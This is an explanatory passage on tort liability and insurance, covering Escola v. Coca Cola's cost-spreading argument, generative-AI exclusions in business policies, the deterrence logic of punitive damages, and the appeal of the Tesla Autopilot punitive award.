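A party can be liable under any of these principles and still be unable to pay. Insurance is meant to solve that problem. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against the risk of injury and spread the cost among the public. If 2,000 clinics each have a 1% chance per year of an $80,000 judgment, they will face about 20 judgments a year, totaling $1.6 million. That is $800 a year per clinic before the insurer's own costs, and a small clinic can pay about $67 a month much more easily than $80,000 at once.

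Insurers can also reward care, for instance by charging a clinic less if a nurse handles dose questions. But if every clinic pays the same premium, insurance gives them less reason to be careful. Some clinics may also have no cover for harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general business policies. A small clinic with that exclusion could easily become the bankrupt defendant in the example above.

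Punitive damages are supposed to deter wrongdoing that compensation alone would not. If only one in five injured people sues, a company that pays each claimant $100,000 has caused $500,000 of harm for every $100,000 it pays. Another $400,000 in punitive damages would make it bear the full cost. Tesla's total bill was 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would fit this reasoning if roughly one in six comparable victims collected. Juries rarely reason this way, and Florida law instead makes punitive damages depend on whether the defendant's misconduct was intentional or grossly negligent. Florida also doesn't let a company insure against punitive damages for its own wrongdoing, because the insurer's other customers would then pay the penalty.

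Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that $200 million in punitive damages makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a party's share of the fault doesn't determine how serious its conduct was. A company can bear a third of the fault for ignoring a known danger, while the driver bears two thirds for a moment's inattention. The foundation's better argument is that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to deserve punishment.

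The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be $127.7 million. If it counted the victims' whole loss, the limit would be $387 million, and the $200 million punitive award could stand.
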